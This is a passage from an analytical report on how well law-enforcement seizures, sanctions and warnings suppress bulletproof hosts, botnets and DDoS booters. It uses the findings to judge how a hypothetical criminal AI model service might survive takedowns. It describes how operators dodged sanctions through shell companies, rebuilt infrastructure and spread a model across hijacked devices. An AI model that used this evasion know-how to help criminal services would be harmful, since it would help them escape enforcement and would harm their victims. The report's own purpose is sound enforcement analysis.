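A raid can seize both the servers and the evidence on them, and is simplest when the host owns its building. In September 2019, German police raided CyberBunker, which ran its servers in a former NATO bunker in Traben-Trarbach. A court later convicted eight people of belonging to a criminal organisation, but acquitted them of aiding their customers' crimes. Hosting a criminal's server does not by itself prove that the operator knew about a particular crime.

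On 12 November 2025, Dutch police seized about 250 physical servers in The Hague and Zoetermeer from a host that was reportedly CrazyRDP. heise online's *Bulletproof Hosting Providers Targeted by Law Enforcement* reports that these machines ran thousands of virtual servers (separately rented systems that share a physical machine). The host had come up in more than 80 cybercrime investigations since 2022. Police said criminals could no longer use the seized infrastructure. However, customers with backups could have rented servers elsewhere.

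In October 2026, Dutch police seized about 50 servers from a Limburg data centre that also housed lawful customers' machines. *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the police obtained information on more than 3,000 of the host's customers and began looking for them. At the same time, the FBI and German police acted against other suspects in the investigation.

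The customer records may matter more than the machines. At MaxiDed's prices, 50 ordinary servers would rent for about $7,300 a month, so the bulletproof hosting trade could easily replace them. A customer whose name or payment details the police have remains exposed even after renting another server. It is too early to know how many of the 3,000 customers the police will identify, since many probably gave false names.

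### Sanctions: Zservers, Aeza and Media Land

Sanctions freeze a host's assets in the countries that impose them and make it risky for banks and suppliers there to deal with it. They do not switch off any machines. In 2025, the United States and its allies sanctioned three Russian hosts.

America, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers on 11 February. Two days later, Dutch police announced that they had taken 127 of its servers in Amsterdam offline, according to SecurityWeek's *127 Servers of Bulletproof Hosting Service Zservers Seized by Dutch Police*. The police had been investigating for a year but made no arrests, so Zservers' remaining staff were free to rent more machines. There seems to be no public data on whether they did.

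America sanctioned Aeza on 1 July. That November, the three governments also sanctioned Hypercore, a British company to which the US Treasury said Aeza had moved its network. Aeza had thus found another company to operate through within five months, and the authorities had to sanction that company separately.

The same November announcement covered Media Land, the business of Alexander Volosovik, the Russian host known as yalishanda. Intel 471 had known his name since 2017, and KrebsOnSecurity (2019) published clues to it six years before the sanctions. The sanctions also named three related companies, which should have made it harder for him to simply change the name on the contracts.

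Even so, his service was still fully operational in April 2026. It began to fail late that month, around the time he was put under house arrest in a Russian payment fraud case. The timing suggests that this case did more to interrupt the business than five months of foreign sanctions. The European Union did not sanction him until July, and American prosecutors unsealed an indictment the next day.

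### Stark Industries

The best-documented case is Stark Industries Solutions. Two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, registered the company in Britain two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It sold servers and anonymity services and became a major source of attacks on European websites by the pro-Russian group NoName057(16). Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025) describes Stark as largely a front for the brothers' main company, PQ.Hosting.

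Recorded Future reconstructed the company's moves from registry records. ELLIO's *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning* tracked the same networks using decoy machines that log hostile traffic.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Stark transfers address blocks to UFO Hosting, a new company in Moscow |
| 8 May 2025 | Radio Free Europe reports, from a leaked document, that the EU plans to sanction the brothers |
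| 13–16 May 2025 | A new Moldovan entity, PQ Hosting Plus, appears in the registry and takes over Stark's network number |
| 20 May 2025 | The EU sanctions Stark and both brothers |
| 29 May 2025 | PQ.Hosting renames itself THE.Hosting and transfers its assets to a Dutch company, WorkTitans |
| 24 June 2025 | THE.Hosting gets a new network number |
| August–October 2025 | Hostile scanning shifts from the old network to the new one |
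| 18 May 2026 | Dutch investigators seize more than 800 servers and arrest two men |
| 26 May 2026 | The new network is still online and still scanning |

The leak gave the brothers twelve days' notice, but they had probably expected trouble earlier, because the transfers to Moscow began in April. Recorded Future judged the sanctions "largely ineffective". By the end of 2025, ELLIO's decoys were recording more than two million scanning sessions a month from THE.Hosting.

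KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) points out that the sanctions also missed one of Stark's two main connections to the internet, the Dutch company MIRhosting. WorkTitans used MIRhosting too. KrebsOnSecurity says the EU also sanctioned PQ.Hosting, but Recorded Future, which reproduces the entries on the sanctions list, found only Stark and the brothers there.

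A year later, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the Dutch financial crime agency, FIOD, arrested MIRhosting's founder and a business associate on suspicion of making resources available to people under sanctions. Because of the sanctions, prosecutors did not need to show that the men had taken part in any particular cyberattack. The founder denies wrongdoing. He says that the equipment and customers had moved to WorkTitans before the sanctions and that the move was not meant to evade them. But Recorded Future found that PQ.Hosting announced the transfer to WorkTitans nine days after the sanctions, which does not fit the first part of his account. Even an earlier move could have been evasion, since the brothers had advance notice of the sanctions.

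After the raid, THE.Hosting told its customers that it could not recover the data on the seized servers. CNews' *Европа нанесла удар по российским хостинг-провайдерам и VPN* (2026) reported that on 2 June nLighten, a data-centre owner, cut the power to racks without warning, which also disrupted other Russian hosts and VPN services. A data-centre owner that fears prosecution may therefore shut down more servers than the police seized.

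But the hostile traffic continued. ELLIO saw about 20 attacking addresses from THE.Hosting on the day of the raid, 28 the next day and 32 the day after, which was its normal rate. On 26 May the network still announced 484 address blocks, including some inherited from Stark. After a server is seized, the network can assign its IP address to another machine, even in another country.

MIRhosting said after the raid that it had paused its services to WorkTitans. KrebsOnSecurity had earlier found that WorkTitans had no other internet connection. If the pause took full effect, WorkTitans must have found another carrier within days, because its traffic was still reaching ELLIO on 26 May.

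ELLIO's figures are good evidence that THE.Hosting survived, but they also suggest that it shrank after the raid. A few dozen scanning addresses are a tiny part of a business that had lost 800 servers, and scanning can continue while other customers leave. About a third of the address ranges that ELLIO had seen in the previous 90 days had disappeared from the internet since the raid, and none had reappeared under another network number, so ELLIO concluded that the operation had shrunk rather than moved. Its measurements cover only eight days after the raid, so they can't show whether THE.Hosting recovered or continued to decline.

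### What the Virtualine seizure left running

In October 2026, the FBI seized the domain that the host Virtualine used for its main website, where customers could order servers and pay. That makes it harder for new customers to find Virtualine and easier for impostors to take their money. But the company also used at least five other names and advertised on criminal forums, so it had other ways to reach customers.

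The seizure did not disconnect the servers that customers were already renting. Prosecutors described a site that sold sexual images of children and adults, and said Virtualine had helped to build a second site for it. According to the US Department of Justice's *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), Virtualine was hosting the second site "to this day". Customers' sites have their own domains and addresses, so they can stay online when the host's sales website disappears.

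Virtualine had also prepared for pressure on individual servers. In March 2026 it advertised a plan for customers who were the subject of an official police request. It would move the customer's machine to an apparently unrelated shell company and switch it back on. An investigator who followed up the request would then have to start again with a new company.

Dutch police carried out the Limburg raid on the day the Justice Department announced the seizure, and the FBI was involved in both cases. The authorities had not confirmed that the Limburg servers belonged to Virtualine. If the servers were Virtualine's, the combined operation took them as well as a domain.

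### A weaker trade or a more divided one?

Intel 471 argues that a year of arrests, sanctions and seizures has split a market that a few veterans used to dominate. Former resellers and new brands are now taking their customers. A seller called reming, who had allegedly resold Volosovik's service, launched a replacement after that service failed. Another seller, fluxy, had opened a similar service in March, possibly using some of the same machines. One established host, ccweb, stopped advertising and went private, though Intel 471 could not confirm why.

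If the arrests had weakened the trade by making criminal hosting scarce, the remaining sellers could charge more. Reming instead advertised better reliability at the same price as earlier services, starting at $80 for one domain. One advertisement is weak evidence, but it is more consistent with plentiful supply than with a shortage.

The domain counts are hard to interpret. Of the domains that Intel 471 followed on Volosovik's service, 36% stopped working between April and June 2026, but many might have gone offline anyway because phishing sites and similar operations are often short-lived. Intel 471 did not compare them with domains on a host that the authorities had left alone. It also did not measure the total size of the market before and after the arrests.

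Some customers did lose protection. Intel 471 found 84 of the surviving domains behind Cloudflare, which responds to police requests and may remove them. Newer hosts may also be less careful than established ones, giving investigators more mistakes to work with. But the trade is now split among more hosts, so police have more of them to pursue and closing any one achieves less. There is only weak evidence that the trade has shrunk.

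### A customer who needs accelerators

A rogue model service could easily put its front end on a bulletproof host, as the stolen-access marketplace Silver did. Finding new servers to run the model should be harder. MaxiDed's customers could treat servers as disposable because supply exceeded demand, prices were low and delivery was quick. One listing promised a Linux server within 24 hours. Accelerator servers are scarcer and much more expensive, and a merchant is unlikely to have thousands of them unsold.

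A takedown would also cost a model service more. A MaxiDed customer with a high-risk server paid about $174 a month, so losing six days cost about $34. If a model service paid $12,000 a month for accelerators, an invented but plausible figure, the same six days would cost about $2,300. An operator who owned its machines and kept them in somebody else's data centre could lose all of them in one raid.

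The company renting accelerators to a model service might never receive a complaint about it, which gives the service an advantage over most of a bulletproof host's customers. Spam and scanning reach strangers, who complain to the company that owns the IP addresses. A model service answers only people who query it, and if one of them uses an answer in a fraudulent email, that email comes from another machine.

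The operator might therefore be able to rent the accelerators from an ordinary company under a false name, without using a bulletproof host. That company would probably close the account if the police asked, but the police would first have to find out which company it was. The decoys and blocklists that exposed THE.Hosting would be little help, because they work by detecting hostile traffic.

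## What have botnet takedowns achieved?

An operator who cannot safely rent machines might hijack them, as botnet operators do. Police and technology companies have cut off as many as a million hijacked computers in one operation, but the botnets mostly came back, some within days and others after months. In the well-documented cases, the botnet that stayed down longest returned after about ten months, following an operation in which police also freed the hijacked computers from the operators' control.

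### How a botnet gets its orders

Malware on a hijacked computer regularly contacts a command server for instructions. Operators usually hide their most important server. The U.S. Department of Justice notes in an indictment that botnets typically have several tiers of command devices. Emotet, once the largest botnet, turned some of its victims' computers into relays that passed messages up to the next tier. According to Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022), these relays once made up as much as 80% of Emotet's known command servers.

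Defenders have three main technical moves:

- They can seize or disable the command servers. The malware stays on the victims' computers and keeps calling, so the operator can regain control by getting a new server to answer.
- They can sinkhole the botnet's domains, which means redirecting them to servers that defenders run. The infected computers then call a machine that gives no criminal orders, and defenders can record their addresses and warn the owners.
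- They can send the infected computers an instruction that disables or deletes the malware. This usually requires control of the botnet's own channel, and a court's permission to change strangers' computers.

Some malware makes sinkholing harder by calculating a long list of domain names, of which the operator needs to register only one. Defenders who work out the formula can calculate the same list. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, the company did this in March 2020 against Necurs, a botnet that had infected more than nine million computers, and blocked over six million domains that the malware was due to generate.

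A botnet can also run without a central server. In Sality, infected computers passed instructions directly to one another, and at its peak the operator could reach up to a million of them. Investigators still sinkholed it on 31 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026), but the effort took years, much longer than seizing a server.

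### Five botnets and malware services

| Target | Action | What the authorities or companies did | First known return |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrickBot | October 2020 | Disabled 120 of 128 known servers | It kept operating |
| Emotet | January 2021 | Took over several hundred servers and cut off infected computers | About ten months |
| Qakbot | August 2023 | Redirected the botnet's traffic and sent an uninstaller | About three months |
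| Lumma | May 2025 | Seized or blocked about 2,300 domains | Within days |
| DanaBot | May 2025 | Disrupted its servers and charged 16 people | About six months |

Microsoft's attack on TrickBot had the narrow aim of keeping ransomware (malware that locks files until the victim pays) away from the American election on 3 November 2020. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) says the company and its partners disabled 62 of the 69 servers they first identified. The operators tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft returned to court for further orders and disabled 58 of those. Microsoft could find a new server, choose a legal method and get it switched off in under three hours.

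Microsoft's operation against TrickBot seemed at first to keep the botnet's operators busy rebuilding instead of launching new attacks, but this did not last. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 TrickBot victims in the 11 months after the operation. Removing 94% of the known servers evidently did not reduce the harm by 94%, because a few working servers can command many infected computers.

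Police went further against Emotet, a botnet that spread through email attachments and whose operators sold access to infected computers, often to ransomware gangs. In January 2021, police took control of Emotet's infrastructure from the inside and redirected the infected computers to police-controlled servers, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). The infected computers regularly fetched updates from Emotet's servers. Police replaced the malware on those servers with their own file, which stopped any computer that downloaded it from communicating with the gang, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. On 25 April, police had roughly one million computers uninstall Emotet, SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* reports.

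Emotet returned in mid-November 2021, when computers infected with TrickBot began installing it. The file police had used against Emotet removed its control but left other malware in place, so TrickBot stayed on computers that had carried both. An operation against one botnet can therefore fail because another is still running.

How far Emotet recovered depends on the measure. Ladutska and colleagues estimated that in the weeks after its return, Emotet was at least half as active as it had been in January 2021. Black Lotus Labs counted about 130,000 infected computers between November and early March, compared with 1.6 million identified by investigators before the takedown. The earlier count covered more than nine months and the later one less than four, which exaggerates the difference. Even so, Emotet had probably lost most of its network, and it did not start adding infected computers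 in large numbers until January 2022.

In August 2023, the FBI identified more than 700,000 computers infected with Qakbot, redirected the botnet's traffic through its own servers and instructed the computers to download an uninstaller, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. It also seized more than $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. The U.S. attorney said the seizures would stop Qakbot from returning, but the botnet was back three months later, Lyons reported in The Register.

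The 2023 operation did great damage to the botnet but did not end the business that used it. The alleged leader, Rustam Gallyamov of Moscow, also found a way to work without a botnet. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme* describes "spam bomb" attacks, in which the gang flooded a company with unwanted email to trick employees into granting access to their computers. Prosecutors allege that he was still organising these attacks in January 2025. By then the FBI had seized more than 170 bitcoin and $4 million in other cryptocurrency from him, but he was free.

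### Lumma: back to normal by July

Lumma is an infostealer, a program that copies passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from a victim's computer. Its developers rent it to hundreds of other criminals, who find their own victims. Microsoft counted more than 394,000 Windows devices infected with Lumma between March and May 2025.

That May, an American court allowed Microsoft to seize or block about 2,300 domains, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer*. The company redirected more than 1,300 to sinkholes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Seizes Domains Behind Major Information-Stealing Malware Operation* reports the seizure of another five, which Lumma's administrators and customers used to log in.

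Recorded Future (2025) found that Lumma re-established its infrastructure within days. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* reports that Lumma targeted only slightly fewer of the company's customers' accounts in May, and that the number returned to its usual level over June and July. The operators also moved many domains away from Cloudflare, often to Russian hosting companies that may be less willing to respond to foreign police.

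Lumma's main developer wrote on a criminal forum that police could not physically seize his server because of the country it was in. He said they instead broke in through a flaw in its remote-management system and twice wiped every disk, including the backups. He has obvious reasons to make himself look resilient, and the authorities have not confirmed the method. If he is right, investigators can destroy data on a server they cannot seize, but the operator still has the machine and can start again.

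Lumma may have recovered quickly partly because it didn't need to keep control of its victims' computers for long. A botnet that sells continuing access loses what it sells when defenders disconnect those computers. An infostealer like Lumma has often already taken the passwords by then, and its customers can infect other people's computers. Recorded Future saw no sign of those customers leaving after the seizure. Lumma is therefore a closer match than such a botnet for a rogue model service, which could also resume business once its paying customers learned the new address.

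Many of Lumma's customers did leave later in 2025, when somebody published the identities of the service's alleged core members. Trend Micro found a marked decline in Lumma's activity as they moved to rival infostealers, including Vidar and StealC. Fear and distrust seem to have driven away more customers than the loss of 2,300 domains. But the customers who moved could keep stealing with another program, and Lumma's activity began to rise again in the week of 20 October.

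### Operation Endgame

Since 2024, police in Europe and North America have run a joint campaign called Operation Endgame, mainly against malware that gives ransomware gangs and other criminals their first access to a computer. They usually target several kinds of this malware in the same week.

| Phase | Main targets | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Several botnets, including SmokeLoader and IcedID | More than 100 servers, more than 2,000 domains, four arrests |
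| May 2025 | Qakbot, TrickBot, DanaBot, Latrodectus and three others | About 300 servers, 650 domains, 20 international arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT and Elysium | One arrest, with millions of stolen logins found |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC and Amadey | 326 servers, 142 domains |
| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader and StealC | 235 servers, 257 domains |

The figures come from Fortune (2024) for the first phase, Albanian Daily News' *Operation ENDGAME Strikes Again* for the second, TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* for the third, Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) for the fourth and Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, for the fifth. They measure what police took and are weak evidence of how much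 crime police prevented. To measure prevention, researchers would need infection counts from before and after each phase, including infections by rival malware.

Some malware has returned after a takedown or been targeted more than once. TrickBot and Qakbot were targets again in May 2025, years after the operations that were supposed to have crippled them. DanaBot, which was also disrupted that May, reappeared in November with new command servers (Paganini, 2025, *New Danabot Windows version appears in the threat landscape after May disruption*). StealC was a target in both phases of 2026.

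Attacking connected services together could stop a botnet from returning the way Emotet did. In June 2026, Microsoft supported police action against Amadey and StealC with a civil case that treated the two as one conspiracy. Different criminals had developed the programs, but both relied on the same infrastructure. Amadey got into computers, and StealC then took the passwords. Microsoft had linked them to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May, according to Security Affairs' *Europol Disrupts StealC and Amadey Malware Infrastructure in Operation Endgame*.

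Police have also pursued botnet customers. ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting* describes how a database seized in the operation's first phase led investigators to people who had paid for botnet services. A rogue model service with accounts and payments would probably hold similar records, and seizing them could frighten customers who would otherwise wait for the service to reopen.

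### Arrests, new code and continuing seizures

Arresting a malware developer may disrupt a gang for longer than seizing its servers, because the developer may be harder to replace. In *Botnet Spotlight*, Arnold (2026) compares two targets of Operation Endgame. Latrodectus resurfaced after police attacked its infrastructure, whereas Arnold expected a lasting decline in VenomRAT because police had arrested its alleged developer. The forecast is plausible, but Arnold made it less than three months after the arrest. Charges alone seem to do less. Vicens reported that American prosecutors had charged 16 people over DanaBot, but a new version still appeared.

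A developer who is still at large can also repair the weaknesses that police exploited. When Emotet came back, it encrypted its traffic in a new way and collected information about infected computers through a separate module. Black Lotus Labs no longer saw it using victims' computers as relays. Defenders had to study the new version to learn which of their old methods still worked.

The alternative to one large operation is to keep seizing whatever the operators build next. Microsoft has put Lumma into its Statutory Automated Disruption programme, which is meant to stop the service from rebuilding, but has not published figures on how much the programme reduced Lumma's activity. In some other cases, a court monitor lets Microsoft act against new infrastructure as it appears. One arrangement of this kind, against a Chinese espionage group, lasted until June 2025, three and a half years after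 the original seizure.

Dutch police have done something similar to StealC. Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) says they watched continuously for new StealC servers after the June takedown, and that 102 were offline by 12 November, or about five a week. Dutch police removed 80 of them. Replacing the servers must have taken StealC's users time and money, but they kept setting up new ones. Continued seizures can suppress a service for as long as somebody is willing to fund them.

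### NetNut and Popa: a botnet with shareholders

In July 2026, the FBI seized hundreds of domains tied to NetNut, which is owned by Alarum Technologies, a Nasdaq-listed Israeli company. NetNut sold residential proxies, which send a customer's traffic through somebody's home connection so that it seems to come from there. Krebs (2026) reports in *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* that three security firms had linked NetNut to Popa, a botnet of at least two million devices, such as smart TVs and streaming boxes, whose owners had given little or no consent. Alarum had earlier disputed the description of NetNut as a botnet and reserved the right to sue anyone who damaged its brand.

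A listed company is in some ways an easy target, because it has known managers, a bank and investors who dislike bad publicity. But it can defend itself in court and point to lawful customers, so investigators need better evidence than they would against an anonymous criminal. Google saw 316 groups of attackers using suspected NetNut connections in one week of June.

Google also disabled accounts that NetNut used to control devices, and apps that contained its software. It estimated that the action had cut NetNut's supply by millions of devices. But it warned that a proxy company can refill its network by buying capacity from competitors, as IPIDEA, NetNut's biggest rival, had done after Google acted against it earlier that year. NetNut itself had gained customers as a result of that earlier action. A model service that lost its machines could similarly resell another service, and its customers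 might notice only a change in answer quality.

### Could hijacked machines run a model?

Criminals can already get answers from hijacked machines by finding a badly protected server that is running a model, as the suppliers of the marketplace Silver did. But they have to accept whatever model is there, and they lose access when the owner notices the bill or secures the server. A service built this way could survive the loss of any one server, but its growth is limited by the number of exposed servers it can find.

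Splitting one large model across many home devices is much harder. A model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has to pass through all of the model's layers in order. If each device holds a few layers, it has to wait for the previous device to finish its calculation and send the result. With n devices, each needing c seconds to calculate and d seconds to send the result, one token takes about n × (c + d) seconds.

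*Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) presents a system of this kind for willing participants. The system ran BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, across 14 machines in Europe and North America at 0.83 tokens a second, or about six minutes for a 300-token answer. In a test with 12 simulated servers, raising the network delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 cut the speed from 1.24 tokens a second to 0.57. The project later reported up to six tokens a second with a smaller model, Llama 2.

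Those machines had good graphics cards, which most hijacked devices lack. The proxy service that police took down in March 2026 controlled 369,000 routers and other devices, according to Eurojust, but a router or a cheap television box has very little memory. Suppose, with invented figures, that each device can spare one gigabyte. At one byte per parameter, BLOOM would need 176 devices. If passing each result to the next device takes 50 milliseconds, the network delay alone would be 8.8 seconds per token, or 44 minutes for a 300-token answer. If each device independently has a 99% chance of staying online that long, all 176 will do so only about 17% of the time. Spare devices could replace any that drop out, but the operator would have to hijack and coordinate more devices.

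Some uses would still be possible. The devices could work on many answers at once, so an operator producing spam overnight might tolerate the delay on each one. A hijacked gaming computer could also run a small model by itself. But a commercial service that offers quick answers from a large model would need far better machines than most botnets contain.

A model split across many devices would also have the weaknesses of a botnet. Each device would need instructions on which layers to load and where to send its results. If police took over the channel carrying those instructions, they could tell the devices to delete their parts of the model.

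## How quickly do seized services return, and what do they lose?

Botnet takedowns are hard to compare because police used different methods against different malware. Booters, websites that sell flooding attacks, are easier to compare because dozens of similar ones lost their domains on the same day, while researchers were already watching them. Booters also run on cheap servers that an operator can replace immediately, so they show roughly how fast a rogue model service could return if a takedown left its accelerators in place.

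### Two waves of seizures

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then working. On 5 May 2023 American authorities seized 13 more domains, belonging to 11 booters. Nine of the 11 had already lost domains in December.

Vu and colleagues worked with the police on the operation, which gave them unusually good data. The seized domains redirected visitors to a page the researchers hosted, so they could count everyone who still tried to visit. Similarweb, a web-analytics company, supplied estimates of traffic to the sites before the seizures and to their new domains. The researchers also followed 52 Telegram channels where booters announced new addresses to their customers.

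| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median return time | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Mean return time | 66 hours | 50 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to a working site | 8 hours | 2 hours |

The mean for the first wave is much higher than the median because a few operators took far longer than the rest. Some waited several days to see what the police would do next, and others promised to return but never did. Those who came back typically erased their logs, asked customers to register again and added free days to subscriptions to make up for the interruption. Nineteen of the 25 kept nearly the same name and changed only the ending of the address.

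By the second wave, operators could set up a new site faster, though they took longer overall to return. They may have waited before buying a domain. However, 11 booters are too few for a reliable statistical comparison. Operators had also begun to move away from American suppliers. American companies had registered 88% of the domains seized in the first wave and 69% of those seized in the second.

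Only about half of the booters returned after the first wave of seizures, but all of them returned after the second. This doesn't show that booters had become more resilient, because most of those in the second wave had survived the first, and the operators most willing to give up had already quit.

### The missing visitors

Before the first wave, the seized domains got about 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. Two weeks after it, the replacement domains got about 5,000. Vu and colleagues describe this as a fall of 80–90%, but these rounded figures give a fall closer to 75–80%.

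The earlier total also includes visits to the 23 booters that never returned. If all 48 had been equally popular, the 25 that did return would have started with about 10,400 to 13,000 visits a day, and falling to 5,000 would mean a loss of 52–62%. The typical returning booter may therefore have lost a smaller share of its customers than the headline figure, but it still seems to have lost over half its visitors after a few days' interruption.

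Some visitors probably never learned the new address. Booters had nearly vanished from search results, partly because Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) asked Google to remove them, and a popular site that listed working booters closed after the first wave. Messages in the seized booters' Telegram channels also fell over two months, from about 1,000 a week to 300.

Few of these customers were experienced criminals. About 2% of visits to the seized domains came through a public proxy or similar service, and none came through Tor. A quarter of the IP addresses were used to visit more than one seized domain. That suggests at least a quarter of customers already knew of another booter, though one person can use several addresses and several people can share one.

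### Six weeks of fewer attacks

A booter's lost visitors may buy attacks from someone else, so the researchers also measured attacks, using four sources. The first two were Hopscotch and AmpPot, networks of decoy machines that imitate the misconfigured computers booters use to multiply their traffic. The third was the attack alerts that Netscout, a network-security company, collects from its customers. The fourth was the running total of attacks that many booters display on their websites, which the researchers recorded every Monday.

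They then used the long-term trend and the time of year to estimate how many attacks to expect each week. In the Hopscotch data, the model's coefficient for the first wave was −0.499. The model works in logarithms, so attacks were 39% below the expected number (e^(−0.499) ≈ 0.61). The table converts the other coefficients the same way. Its last column gives the change around Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable wave of seizures.

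| Source | Attacks a week before and after the first wave | Modelled change after the first wave | Modelled change at Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| Netscout, attacks of the type booters favour | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

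Vu and colleagues estimate that attacks fell by 20–40% overall, for about six weeks at most. All four sources show a statistically significant drop, which is good evidence that attacks did become less common that winter. How much of the drop the seizures caused is much less certain. Hopscotch and Netscout show almost the same fall a year earlier, when attacks dipped at Christmas anyway, so the researchers treat their estimate as an upper bound. The Hopscotch estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3% to one of 62%.

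The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any of the four sources. It was smaller, and it did not coincide with Christmas.

Attacks recovered even though the seized booters did not win back their visitors, so other suppliers must have replaced them. Two large booters that together claimed more than half of all attacks survived both waves but stayed roughly the same size. Many small new booters replaced the lost attacks. After the 2018 seizures, by contrast, the biggest surviving booters took over much of the trade.

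### The 2018 seizures

The FBI seized 15 booter domains on 19 December 2018. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied that operation from inside the networks that carried the attacks. Earlier in 2018, they had bought attacks from four booters and aimed them at their own equipment to learn what booter traffic looked like. One premium package cost $178.84 and promised 80 to 100 gigabits a second. The attack peaked at about 20, still enough to knock many websites offline.

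Two of the four booters later lost their domains in the seizure. Within three days, one of them had a new domain among the million most visited websites. Somebody had registered it in June, six months before the seizure, and left it unused. The researchers' old username and password worked on the new site, so the operator had kept the customer database.

Kopp and colleagues compared traffic in the weeks before and after the seizure, using records from a large internet exchange and two internet providers. Requests to the machines that multiply attack traffic fell sharply. For one type of machine, the exchange carried 22.5% as many packets a day in the 30 days after the seizure as in the 30 days before. But they found no significant reduction in the traffic reaching victims or in the number of systems under attack.

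Those results are hard to reconcile, since fewer requests should produce fewer attacks. Part of the explanation may be that the request count included scans for usable machines and, for some types, legitimate use. The victim count covered only attacks above one gigabit a second, so it could have missed a decline in smaller ones. Another study of the same seizures, which Vu and colleagues cite, did find that attacks fell for a few weeks.

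Kopp and colleagues' explanation is that the FBI had seized only the front end. The misconfigured machines were still online, and anyone else could use them.

### Fake booters and warning adverts

The NCA set up its fake booters before the first wave because it expected customers of the seized sites to look for alternatives. Anyone who registered saw a warning that buying attacks is illegal, and officers visited a few of them in person. The fake sites received 7,001 visits in two months around the seizures. On 30 December they received 1,234, about a third of the combined total for all seized and returning first-wave domains. Their traffic then dropped quickly, and they were mostly inactive about a week later.

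Seven thousand visits is modest, but the NCA also wanted to make people distrust real booters. In March 2023 it revealed the fake sites, so customers knew that any unfamiliar booter might belong to the police. One forum user warned others that the agency was setting traps. It is hard to say how many customers this put off, because the fakes appeared at the same time as the seizures.

The evidence for adverts is better. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA paid for search adverts telling people in Britain who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on other countries continued to rise. This contrast makes it fairly likely that the adverts caused the difference, but the effect disappeared soon after they stopped. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. Similar adverts elsewhere in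 Europe later had mixed results.

Police have since used warnings on a much larger scale. In April 2026, 21 countries took part in a week of action against booters. They took down 53 domains, arrested four people, issued 25 search warrants and sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters, according to a Europol statement quoted in *Operation PowerOFF* (Paganini, 2026). Seized databases contained over three million user accounts, so police sent roughly one warning for every 40 accounts. Many accounts probably had false details or belonged to people with more than one account.

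The police also placed warning messages in the blockchains that customers used for payment. CyberScoop's *Officials seize 53 DDoS-for-hire domains in ongoing crackdown* reports that they had more than 100 web addresses advertising booters removed from search results and bought search adverts aimed at young people. Europol's figures measure police activity, and there does not yet seem to be a study of how many of the 53 sites returned or whether attacks fell.

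Adverts of this kind suit customers who do not realise they are breaking the law or have given it little thought, and these may include some users of nudification services. An advert is unlikely to deter somebody who wants help with a weapon, because that person already knows it is illegal. Police could also cheaply set up fake AI services, as they did with fake booters, since a site that shows a warning after registration does not need a working model.

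### How often would police have to strike?

If police seize a service every T hours and it takes R hours on average to return, it is online (T − R)/T of the time.

The two waves were 142 days (3,408 hours) apart, and the mean return time after the first was 66 hours. A booter that returned was therefore online for about 98% of the interval ((3,408 − 66)/3,408). Police would have to seize it every 132 hours (five and a half days) to keep it offline half the time, and about every 73 hours to keep it offline 90% of the time. The mean is a better average than the median here because it fully counts the slow returns, which add to the total time offline.

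No police force has acted against booters nearly that fast. Each seizure needs evidence, a court order and a registrar's help, while an operator can buy another domain in minutes, so seizing domains more often is a poor way to keep a determined operator offline.

The 98% figure covers only the booters that returned. The 23 that did not were offline for the rest of the interval. If all 48 count equally, they were online for an average of 25/48 × 98%, or about 51% of the time. Almost all of the lost time came from operators who quit rather than from delays among those who came back.

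The customers a service loses also matter more than the time it spends offline. A booter with 1,000 visits a day that goes offline for 66 hours and returns with 40% of its former traffic would miss 2,750 visits during the outage. It would miss another 83,550, about 30 times as many, over the remaining 139 days before the next seizure. A short interruption can do lasting damage to the business if customers don't find the new address or no longer trust the operator.

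That is a loss for the operator, but it reduces harm only if the customers stop using such services. In the booter trade, other suppliers were meeting the demand again within about six weeks.

### Are the seizures futile?

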